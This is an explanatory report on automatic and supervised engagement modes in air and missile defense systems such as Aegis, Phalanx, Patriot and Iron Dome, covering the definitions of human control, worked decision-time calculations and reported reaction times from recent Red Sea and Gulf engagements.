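# Reaction time and automatic engagement in air and missile defense

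## What is an autonomous engagement mode?

Air and missile defenses are weapons that find aircraft, missiles, rockets or shells in flight and destroy them before they reach a ship, a base or a city. Well-known examples are Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects a ship at close range; Patriot, a truck-borne US Army missile system; and Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets. An attack may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so designers gave many of these weapons an automatic mode, in which the system fires on targets that meet preset criteria without an operator approving each one. Policy writers usually call this mode autonomous.

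Such modes are much older than modern AI. Bell Laboratories and a radar laboratory at MIT invented the first automatic air defense system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and the operating principle has hardly changed since, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The software follows fixed rules. Engineers can trace why a given input to Aegis or Patriot produced a given output, which they often cannot do with machine learning, as the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in an April 2026 paper. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a review by the Dutch peace organization PAX, describes ship guns such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper as the main early examples of autonomous weapons and says they raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns.

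### One missile, step by step

When a missile skims the sea toward a warship, the crew and its computers have to detect it, track it, identify it, assign a weapon, fire, and check the result. These steps make up the engagement sequence.

Radar and computers do almost all of the detection and tracking. The radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echoes, and the computer combines successive echoes into a track with a position, a speed and a predicted path. An operator sees the track as a symbol on a screen and can watch it or ask another ship about it, but could not work out its path by hand in the time available.

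Every later step depends on identification, which usually relies on only a few criteria. SIPRI lists two, trajectory and velocity. The Phalanx computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun does not engage if the speed is above or below a preset range, whose limits the crew can change by hand. These checks do not establish what the object is. A person can add information the radar lacks, such as a flight schedule or a radio call. During operations, crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the computer, which uses them to mark zones where it is safe to fire.

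A further check is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft carry equipment to answer. A correct reply marks the aircraft as a friend. A missing reply does not prove that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft will also fail to answer if its equipment is broken or has the wrong code. As SIPRI notes, IFF can positively identify only friends, and last-ditch guns like Phalanx rarely have it.

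Whether the crew may then shoot depends on its rules of engagement, the orders from a military authority that set out when, where and against whom its forces may use force. For example, a rule might permit fire only at an object that has shown hostile intent, or only at one that has been positively identified. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the applicable rules. In an automatic mode, settings such as a minimum target speed or a sector closed to fire have to replace some of the orders that a person would otherwise interpret.

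The computer next ranks the threats and matches weapons to them. A short-range gun engages the most imminent threat. Iron Dome's computer predicts where a rocket will land to judge whether it is worth an interceptor. In one mode, the system then waits for an operator to approve the launch. In the other, it fires as soon as the track meets the criteria, while an operator watches and can abort. The radar keeps following the track after the shot, and if the missile is still coming, the crew or the computer must engage again with less time left.

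The whole engagement sequence can be very short. Rapier, Britain's main air defense system at the time of SIPRI's survey, needed six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, too many for any crew to decide on one at a time.

So even an operator who approves every shot is judging a picture that a computer has assembled. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describe the same dependence in a fighter cockpit. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, even as an image, and decides to engage based on radar data, altitude, airspeed and IFF signals. Scharre and Horowitz still count this as human control, because a person has chosen that particular aircraft.

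### Three categories and three loops

The Department of Defense also classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Other steps may be automatic, including finding and tracking the target, timing the shot, and terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the weapon on its final approach. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch is still semi-autonomous because a person chose its target.

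Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator action. The Department of Defense calls such a system operator-supervised if it is designed to let an operator stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

Much of the public debate instead classifies weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop". In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", an operator-supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one has its human "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the Department of Defense counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon. A Phalanx in its automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but not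 to people who reserve the term for weapons that allow no human intervention.

Whether a mode is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or a model of aircraft. In air defense, an operator who approves fire on six missiles now on the screen has fairly clearly selected a specific group. An operator who turns on a mode that will fire at anything fast and inbound has described a class, and the computer will find its members. If two more missiles appear behind the six, it is arguable whether the approval covers them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the US national security law journal Just Security, raises the same difficulty for a drone swarm sent against a tank formation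 that scatters before the drones arrive. It criticizes the Pentagon for never making clear how tightly bound a group must be.

These categories describe control over a task, not the machine's sophistication. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three meanings of autonomy: the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that work with no human in the loop, but only the land mine is a weapon. Phalanx is also a simple machine, with a few rules about speed and direction, but it performs a grave task with little human input per shot.

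Specialists disagree on how much should follow from the label "autonomous." Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, with supervised defenses a notable exception, and warned that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons would miss what was new. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality" and says the new element is machine learning. Both descriptions fit the same hardware, and the choice between them matters mostly for judging what the record of the old systems can teach about the new ones.

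The official definitions may soon change. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an updated directive within 90 days, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Why "is Patriot autonomous?" has no single answer

One system can have several modes. SIPRI found that air defense fire control systems offer both approval of each launch and supervised automatic fire, and that the choice of mode for Patriot or Iron Dome depends on the kind of threat, how close it is, and the circumstances. Short-range guns probably use the supervised automatic mode as standard because they are the last line of defense, but this is SIPRI's assumption, because militaries publish too little about their practice for a detailed comparison. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defense against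 anti-ship cruise missiles. The same Patriot battery can thus be a semi-autonomous weapon system at one time and an operator-supervised autonomous one at another. The Department of Defense's approval rules expressly cover weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation".

The same holds outside air defense. The US company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire attack on its own under an operator's supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets this to mean that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to allow it. A useful question about Patriot's autonomy would specify the mode, the type of target and the moment.

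### Activation, approval and veto

People can control an autonomous engagement mode at three points, and treating these as one causes much confusion. Activation is the decision to switch the mode on and limit it to certain sectors, speeds and kinds of target. Approval is consent to a particular shot. A veto stops a shot that the system would otherwise take or has already begun.

| Category | Activation | Approval | Veto |
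|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) | Yes | Yes, for each target or specific group | Before launch by withholding approval; afterward only if the crew can recall or destroy the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (human on the loop) | Yes | No | Yes, if the operator acts in time |
| Autonomous without supervision (human out of the loop) | Yes | No | No |

Approval and veto modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, so choosing between them also means choosing which mistake a slow operator will make. If the system needs approval, it doesn't fire while the operator hesitates, and the ship may be hit. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires unless stopped in time, and if the track was a friendly aircraft, its crew may die.

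A veto can also save the object under attack or only prevent the next wrong shot. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that controllers of fast defenses may be unable to intervene before an inappropriate engagement occurs. They can still shut the system down afterward, and because they are on the same ship or base, they can do so at the hardware if the software fails. The US definition of operator supervision allows the weaker kind of veto, since it refers to stopping engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage", not to preventing every mistaken one.

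Activation takes place under the least time pressure, sometimes hours before any threat appears, and US policy allows commanders to exercise much of the required human judgment at that point. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that reading, a commander who turns on an automatic mode with care has exercised judgment over every shot that follows.

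### How common such defenses are

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised autonomous defenses. Their list includes countries with small navies, such as Bahrain and New Zealand, which both use Phalanx. The list is somewhat generous. For example, South Africa appears in the underlying tables only as the maker of a vehicle-protection system that was expected in 2015.

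In 2017, SIPRI found automatic air defense systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI included "semi-automatic" systems, and the oldest model in its data, the Soviet S-75, dates from 1957, so the increase from 30 to 89 does not measure two years of spread. The larger figure shows how many countries own air defenses with automated targeting, but neither count shows how many ever let those systems fire without approval.

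### The claim under test

Critics of automated weapons argue that when humans cannot make a decision in time, the machine in effect makes it, even if the decision is formally reserved for humans. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an early version of this argument in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz excerpt. Heyns warned that a supervisor's power to override may be limited in reality, because the machine processes information in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to that information, leaving the supervisor "de facto out of the loop". Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more bluntly that short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

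The group proposes a law guaranteeing at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders. The law would exempt time-critical defensive systems. This is a considerable concession by the group that a guaranteed pause would defeat the purpose of the weapons with the longest record of automatic fire.

A military may openly replace operator approval with a veto, as the designers of automatic modes did, or it may formally require approval while operators, short of time, accept whatever the computer proposes. The second case is harder to detect because the log records an operator's consent whether or not the operator evaluated the proposal.

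A serious reply to the claim that the human decision has eroded is that militaries deliberately moved it to an earlier point, when there was time to think. SIPRI reports that militaries intend all air defense systems to operate under human supervision, with a commander who decides whether to activate the weapon and can stop it at any time. Scharre and Horowitz add that, up to 2015, militaries had used supervised systems only to defend occupied bases and vehicles against objects, never against people. The strength of this reply depends on what the commander can foresee at activation. On an empty sea, a rule that lets the system engage only missile-speed objects closing on the ship leaves little to judge later. Near a busy air corridor, the same rule leaves much more to judge, and the commander has to use the veto in cases the settings did not account for.

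## How much time does a defender have to decide?

An approval or veto is useful only if the operator has enough time to decide. The decision margin is the number of seconds left for that decision after subtracting the time needed for tracking and the interceptor's flight from the threat's approach time. For a ship under attack from a sea-skimming missile, the margin can be estimated from the curvature of the Earth and a few speeds.

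### The arithmetic for one missile

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship's radar cannot pick up a low missile until it comes over the horizon. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and detection becomes possible when the two meet. With heights in meters, this gives:

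radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar is 20 m above the water and a missile flies 5 m above it, so the horizon is about 27.6 km away. This is the detection distance, D, if the radar picks up the missile as soon as it appears.

The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 2 km from the ship, because debris from a closer hit could still strike it. This closest acceptable intercept is m. At speed v, the missile needs (D − m)/v seconds to fly from the horizon to that point. The interceptor, at speed u, must launch m/u seconds before then. The radar and computer also need t seconds to build a track firm enough to shoot at. The rest is available for a decision:

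decision margin = (D − m)/v − m/u − t

Suppose that the interceptor flies at 800 m/s and tracking takes 10 seconds. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 85 seconds to reach the 2 km point. Tracking and the interceptor's 2.5-second flight take up 12.5 of those seconds, leaving a margin of about 73. A missile at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers the same distance in 30 seconds and leaves a margin of about 18. The second missile is not quite three times as fast, but it leaves only about a quarter of the margin, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 12.5 seconds in both cases.

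Real crews would usually have less time, because radar echoes from waves can delay detection and somebody has to notice the new track and report it.

If an operator needs ten seconds to examine each track and approve a shot, and several missiles arrive together, that operator can approve seven shots against the slower kind before the margin runs out, but only one against the faster kind. Scharre and Horowitz describe supervised automatic modes as a defense against attacks that come too fast for a human to respond. In this example, one person has time to respond to a single fast missile but not to judge two that arrive at once.

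### The cost of a second shot

Interceptors can miss, so a crew wants time to fire again. Suppose it takes five seconds to see that the first shot has failed. The second interceptor must launch 2.5 seconds before the missile reaches the 2 km point, so the first intercept attempt must come at least 7.5 seconds before the missile gets there. This moves the first intercept out to 4.25 km against the slower missile and 8.4 km against the faster one. The first interceptor needs more than ten seconds to fly 8.4 km.

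| Missile speed | Margin for one shot | Margin if the second shot needs no approval | Margin if the second shot needs its own ten-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 73 s | 63 s | 49 s |
| 850 m/s | 18 s | 2 s | None (18 s too late) |

A crew that insists on approving each shot at a fast missile won't have time for a second shot. It can avoid this tradeoff by firing several interceptors at once, which saves time but uses more ammunition. After Patriot crews defended Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar, in June 2025, retired Army colonel David Shank estimated that they had fired two to four interceptors at each incoming missile (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*).

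### Why the US built air defense computers

The US military faced the problem of tracking many aircraft at once in 1945, when Japanese kamikaze pilots attacked its ships off Okinawa. Radar operators called out positions, and plotters marked them by hand on a board. Each additional aircraft meant more reports to relay, which left the board further out of date.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense writes that those raids prompted the military to begin automating air defense, and that the threat of atomic air attack on the United States sped this up. From the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) directed the continent's air defense. Its computers combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defenses were within range, and the operators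 then ordered the engagement. In 1956, the Navy began work on the Naval Tactical Data System, a smaller version for groups of warships.

These computers first shortened the tracking time, t, and left the order to fire with people. Later, SAGE could send updates to the weapons without a person relaying them. Patriot and Aegis, which the Army and Navy introduced in the 1980s, added automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators. Work stresses that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

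### Flight times by threat

The weapons that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024 all travelled roughly the same distance, at least 1,200 km, so their flight times can be compared. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Missile Attack Against Israel* and The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel* roughly agree on those times. Flight times for short-range rockets and mortar shells can be calculated. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees over a distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 m/s². This is a rough guide for rockets too, since their motors burn out early.

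| Threat | Distance | Time in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar shell | 4 km | About 29 seconds (calculated) |
| Short-range rocket | 40 km | About 90 seconds (calculated) |
| Ballistic missile | Iran to Israel | 12 minutes (The Iran Primer); under 15 minutes (Iran Watch) |
| Cruise missile | Iran to Israel | At least an hour and a half (Iran Watch); about two hours (The Iran Primer) |
| Attack drone | Iran to Israel | Seven hours or more (Iran Watch); up to nine hours (The Iran Primer) |

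Flight time sets only an upper limit on the decision margin. A cruise missile may spend two hours in the air, but if it flew at a height of 5 m and the defender's only radar were at 20 m, the radar would detect it only near the end of its flight. At 735 km/h, the speed Iran Watch gives for Iran's Paveh missile, the margin in the worked example would be a little under two minutes.

Rockets and mortar shells, by contrast, climb into view soon after launch and follow a predictable arc, so radar can detect them for most of their short flight. If tracking a mortar shell takes ten seconds and the interceptor's flight takes five, the defender has about 14 seconds left to decide.

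Long-range ballistic missiles also climb high enough for a powerful radar to detect them from far away, but their speed is the main difficulty. Iran's Sejil can exceed 17,000 km/h, according to an Iranian news agency graphic reported by Euronews (2025). In October 2024, Iran fired only ballistic missiles at Israel. According to The Iran Primer, that attack was harder to repel than the one in April, partly because the April attack included slower cruise missiles and drones, which gave Israel and its partners more time to prepare.

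Ballistic missiles already fly at more than five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for "hypersonic", but the term generally refers to weapons that keep up such speeds while flying lower and maneuvering. The horizon formula implies that a sufficiently powerful radar at a height of 20 m could detect a ballistic missile 300 km up from nearly 2,300 km away, but a glider 20 km up from only about 600 km. The glider would cover those 600 km in about six minutes at 1,700 m/s. Its maneuvers would keep the defender from knowing where it was going for part of that time, which in effect lengthens t. A sea-skimming missile at the same speed would leave the illustrative ship less than three seconds to decide.

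Attack drones are slow. At 180 km/h, the cruising speed that Iran Watch gives for Iran's Shahed series, a drone that appeared at 27.6 km would leave a margin of more than eight minutes, enough for one operator to approve 49 shots. The number of drones is what strains the defense. By March 2, 2026, in the first days of the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iran had fired at least 541 attack drones and 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates, and 283 drones and 97 ballistic missiles at Kuwait, according to Forecast International (2026). These totals do not show how many arrived together. A raid is a saturation attack if so many threats arrive at once that the defense cannot handle them one by one. According to Iran Watch, Iran is able to synchronize a large operation. An attacker can make drones and missiles arrive together by launching the drones hours earlier.

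Drones also use up defenders' ammunition. By February 2024 the US Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each, sometimes at drones that could cost about $10,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. Drones often fly low and can come from unexpected directions, according to The National's *One minute to impact* (2026), a report on Kuwait's defenses. That makes some of them hard to see in time, and for those the eight minutes may shrink considerably.

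### What crews have reported

The most specific public figures come from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have fired on merchant ships and US warships since late 2023. In a February 2024 broadcast of the CBS program *60 Minutes*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile, which flies at about 3,000 miles an hour (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same estimate and said that the ship could see such missiles when they were one to two minutes away.

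Cooper told CBS that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact, according to The Palestine Chronicle. At 3,000 miles an hour, a missile covers roughly 60 miles in that time. Some Houthi missiles have a range of about 300 miles, which would take six minutes at the same speed, so the 75-second figure applies to a ship close to the Yemeni coast.

The formula gives a window of about this length for a missile detected 80 km away, one minute from impact. If the crew wants to hit it 20 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s, and tracking takes ten seconds as before, they have about 15 seconds to decide. The Navy does not publish the real values, so the match is only suggestive. Under the same assumptions, a missile detected two minutes from impact would leave about 75 seconds. The captains' figure is shorter, probably because they spend longer on tracking or prefer to shoot early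 to leave time for a second attempt.

Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained the destroyer USS Carney, put the whole process of responding to an anti-ship ballistic missile at "nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He said the crew checks whether the missile is inbound, whether it is within reach of the ship's weapons, and whether any sailors are out on deck. These checks don't identify the object, but the crew hardly needs to identify it, because the speed that leaves so little time also distinguishes a ballistic missile from an airliner or friendly jet. A slower track near a civilian air route would leave more time but be harder to identify.

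These accounts are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that short decision times remove people from the decision. Smith and Robertson described captains and watch officers who still made the decisions, and the Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment of nearly eight months. But the time figures are officers' estimates from interviews, not measurements from ships' logs, and they concern one kind of missile. The officers' confidence that they decided well is also weak evidence that they did, given the mistakes people tend to make under time pressure.

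The totals also give a misleading idea of the pace. On December 26, 2023, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. But a single missile can leave a defender only seconds to respond. In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At the 300 m/s used in the worked example, the missile would have been about six seconds from the ship.

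On land, the best-documented case is Iran's attack on Al Udeid on June 23, 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it at a news conference (transcript in Iran Watch, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, 2025). About 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries remained on the base. Caine said the lieutenant solely responsible for defending it, aged 25 or 26, expected to have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". Within that time the crews "had only seconds to make complex decisions".

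Altman notes that, according to President Trump, Iran had warned it would launch 14 missiles. At ten seconds each, 14 separate approvals would take 140 seconds, longer than the whole engagement. Qatari Patriot crews shared the work, and the Americans may have approved shots faster or in groups, or used automatic fire. Caine's description did not mention the firing mode, so the case shows how little time the crews had, but not how many of the decisions they made themselves.

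Accounts of the 2026 fighting tend to give the number of weapons defeated rather than the time defenders had to react. The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones in 40 days of combat (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). On the Gulf coast nearest Iran, geography alone leaves defenders little time. A senior US military official quoted by Crisis Group gave the reaction time for a ballistic missile fired at the northern end of the Gulf as "single digit minutes".

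### Is the time pressure a choice?

Much of this time pressure results from decisions people made long before the attack. The illustrative ship has only 18 seconds against the fast missile because it relies on the radar on its own mast. In principle, an aircraft with a radar at 3,000 m could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 km. If the ship received the track and the crew trusted it enough to act, they would have more than four minutes against the fast missile and nearly 13 minutes against the slow one. Another ship 50 km closer to the launch site could add about a minute against the fast missile by sharing its tracks. Doubling the mast height to 40 m would add only nine seconds, because detection range depends on the square root of radar height.

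Launch warning can give defenders even more time. A commentator quoted in The Media Line's *Missiles in the Crosshairs as Israel and Iran Escalate Direct Confrontation* said that Israel's detection now extends across Iran, Iraq and Syria, which "gives plenty of response time". Crews in the Red Sea learned to watch for a cruder warning sign, a Houthi reconnaissance drone, which Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* often appeared five or ten minutes before a missile attack.

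Preparation can shorten the decision. At a 2025 conference, Cooper recalled at least three occasions when specialists ashore helped a ship adjust its radar and tactics six to nine hours before it entered danger (Defense One, 2025). A crew can also settle in advance what it will treat as hostile. If that cut the time for each approval from ten seconds to three, one operator could approve five shots against the fast missile instead of one. The margin would still be 18 seconds and, as with activation, much would depend on how well the criteria fit the situation.

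So the objection holds for many attacks, but it weakens as missiles get faster, because the time gained from extra distance is inversely proportional to speed. Another 50 km of warning gives a crew nearly three minutes against a missile at 300 m/s, and less than 11 seconds against one at the Sejil's top speed. Crews also don't fully control the distance. US destroyers sailed near Yemen because they were protecting merchant ships that had to pass through a strait 20 miles wide.

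The attacker also has some control over how much warning the defender gets. Iran carefully signaled its 2025 strike on Al Udeid in advance, but its first missiles at the Gulf states in 2026 landed with little warning, according to Middle East Eye. Before the 2025 strike, crews at Al Udeid had time to turn their launchers north, and most of the base had emptied.

Attackers can also target the sensors that provide the extra time. By April 2026, Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at US bases in five Gulf states, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). A ship that loses its radar aircraft has to rely on the radar on its own mast, and its margin against the fast missile drops from more than four minutes to 18 seconds. A crew that had planned to approve every shot would then have to keep to that plan, with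 time for only one approval, or switch to an automatic mode with settings chosen for a different situation.

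## How do the automatic modes of Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome work?

The decisions a crew hands over in automatic mode differ from system to system. An Aegis crew writes many of the firing rules itself, while a Patriot crew mostly relies on rules that engineers wrote years earlier. Phalanx carries out the whole engagement sequence, and Iron Dome's computer also decides which rockets not to intercept.

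Many details of these modes are secret, including the exact firing criteria and the error rate of the main Aegis radar. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, collected public information on 28 systems and found some of it vague or contradictory. They also caution that technical descriptions do not show which rules of engagement crews follow. Some of the contradictions probably arise because manufacturers have reason to advertise automation, while defense ministries have reason to stress human control. Others arise because a writer describes one mode as if it were the whole system.

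### Aegis

Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, traces Aegis to the US Navy's search in the late 1960s for an air defense against the growing threat from anti-ship missiles. According to Young, radar-directed weapons had already made manual control of the engagement sequence impossible, because only computers could do the calculations that coordinate a radar with a missile. The first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983. The system's main radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. In 2005 the Navy added a defense against ballistic missiles. A later upgrade, which the Navy first tested in 2014, lets a ship engage ballistic and cruise missiles simultaneously.

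*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires them to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Those terms apply to Navy combat systems in general. Popular accounts often call the most automatic Aegis setting "Auto-Special", but that name is hard to trace to an official document. It is better established that the computer can run the engagement sequence as far as choosing a weapon, and that the setting determines whether it then launches or waits for permission. Phillips, in the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest*, described a similar range of planned controls, from automated to semi-automated to manual, that would help one commander direct the air defenses of a battle group.

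Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains how a crew prepares the computer to act alone. Operators enter "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that make the computer take a certain action if a track has certain characteristics. The conditions can refer to the track's position, height, course and speed, its identity, its reply to an IFF query, and its closest point of approach, which is how near it will come to the ship if it keeps going straight. The action can be firing, or something else such as making the radar concentrate on one sector. Before a deployment, the crew studies the weapons it is likely to face and writes statements for them. It should revise these statements when the ship moves to another region. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to explain how people use such doctrine to select and adjust the system's automatic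 reactions.

The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, but an invented example shows how they work. Suppose a crew tells the computer to engage any air track that is inbound, lower than 300 m, faster than 250 m/s, due to pass within 2 km of the ship, and not answering the ship's IFF query. A missile 20 km away, flying low at 300 m/s and three degrees off a direct course, would pass about 1 km from the ship (20 km × sin 3°). If the missile did not answer the query, it would meet every condition and the computer would fire. The computer would not fire at an airliner at 10,000 m, because it is above the height limit.

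Each number in the statement is a tradeoff. A cruise missile as slow as Iran's Paveh, which flies at about 204 m/s, would not trigger it. The crew could include such missiles by lowering the minimum speed to 200 m/s, but then a friendly jet flying low toward the ship at 220 m/s with a broken IFF set would also meet every condition. The system could then shoot down the jet because of the minimum speed the crew chose, without anyone on board deciding to fire on it.

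Statements can also interact. If one orders fire on fast inbound tracks and another forbids fire into a civilian air corridor, the crew has to know which takes priority when a missile flies down the corridor. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire on its own, partly because they did not fully understand how the statements work together. They also distrusted the radar. Turbulent air and cluttered coastlines can make any radar of this kind report objects that are not there or miss real ones.

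The Navy therefore keeps a person in the sequence. According to Montgomery, crews write the doctrine statements so that the sequence stops before launch, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch enables or disables the launchers. A badly written statement should not be able to launch a missile while the switch is off.

The operators also regarded the decision to use lethal force as the captain's. A captain can delegate part of it to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors on watch. *Battle Orders*, a training slide for ship captains, lists the choice of equipment modes among the things a captain's standing orders should cover, and prompts captains to consider how much freedom to give the tactical action officer to release weapons. The mode in use therefore depends partly on who commands the ship.

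Sources differ on how often crews use the fully automatic setting. Montgomery writes that Navy doctrine requires human approval, while SIPRI found that crews use the setting for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. Both can be right if such use is rare. The Red Sea campaign seems consistent with this. US destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen by the end of January 2024, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). Captains who later gave interviews described deciding for themselves within seconds, but did not make clear which setting they used.

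Montgomery thinks the Navy could lose a ship because of its caution. The paper opens with a fictional attack in which the destroyer USS Nitze sails past a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to require permission to fire. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound arrive less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship's interceptors launch too late. At that speed, about 1,020 m/s, the ship in the earlier worked example would have a decision margin of about 13 seconds. An operator who needed ten seconds could approve one shot in time, but not after spending another four seconds doubting the screen. Montgomery also doubts that the person is more reliable than the system, citing the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although Aegis had tracked it correctly.

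### Phalanx

In 1967, small Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. Until then, navies had designed their air defenses mainly against aircraft. The loss added to worries about fast, low-flying missiles, and in the 1970s the US developed Phalanx, a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars. Production began in 1978, and the carrier USS Coral Sea received the gun in 1980, according to Watts and Bode.

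*Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a page from a Navy training manual, describes Phalanx as an essentially stand-alone system and the final defense against missiles that have penetrated a ship's main defenses. Phalanx runs the whole engagement sequence itself because it is the last defense. By the time it has to fire, the ship's longer-range weapons have missed or never fired, perhaps because the main radar or its operators overlooked the missile. A gun that depended on the same radar and operators could fail for the same reason.

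Watts and Bode quote a published outline of Phalanx's automatic cycle. The search radar picks up a threat at 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. A second radar locks on at 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at a distance the software calculates, and continues until it has destroyed or disabled the missile. It then turns to the next threat or stops. Phalanx can reportedly process six threats at once. The outline gives distances, which convert easily into times.

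| Stage | Distance | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the missile | 10 miles | 54 s | 19 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 5 miles | 27 s | 9 s |
| Gun opens fire | 2 miles | 11 s | 4 s |

An operator would have about 16 seconds between lock-on and the first shot to check the slower missile, and less than six to check the faster one.

Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, a technique called closed-loop spotting. Gunners used to do this by watching where their shells fell, but Phalanx uses radar to track both the missile and its own bullets. Its computer measures the angle between the two and moves the barrels to close it. At 1,500 m, an aiming error of one thousandth of a radian, or about 0.06 degrees, puts the bullets 1.5 m off, enough to miss a missile less than half a meter wide.

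The corrections also have to be quick. If bullets average 1,000 m/s and the missile approaches at 300 m/s, bullets fired when the missile is 2 km away meet it after about 1.5 seconds. Each measurement near the target therefore shows where the gun was aiming a second or two earlier. Against the faster missile, the first bullets fired from 2 miles arrive after about 1.7 seconds, which leaves the gun only about two seconds to correct its aim from the radar's measurements, and no gunner could do this by eye.

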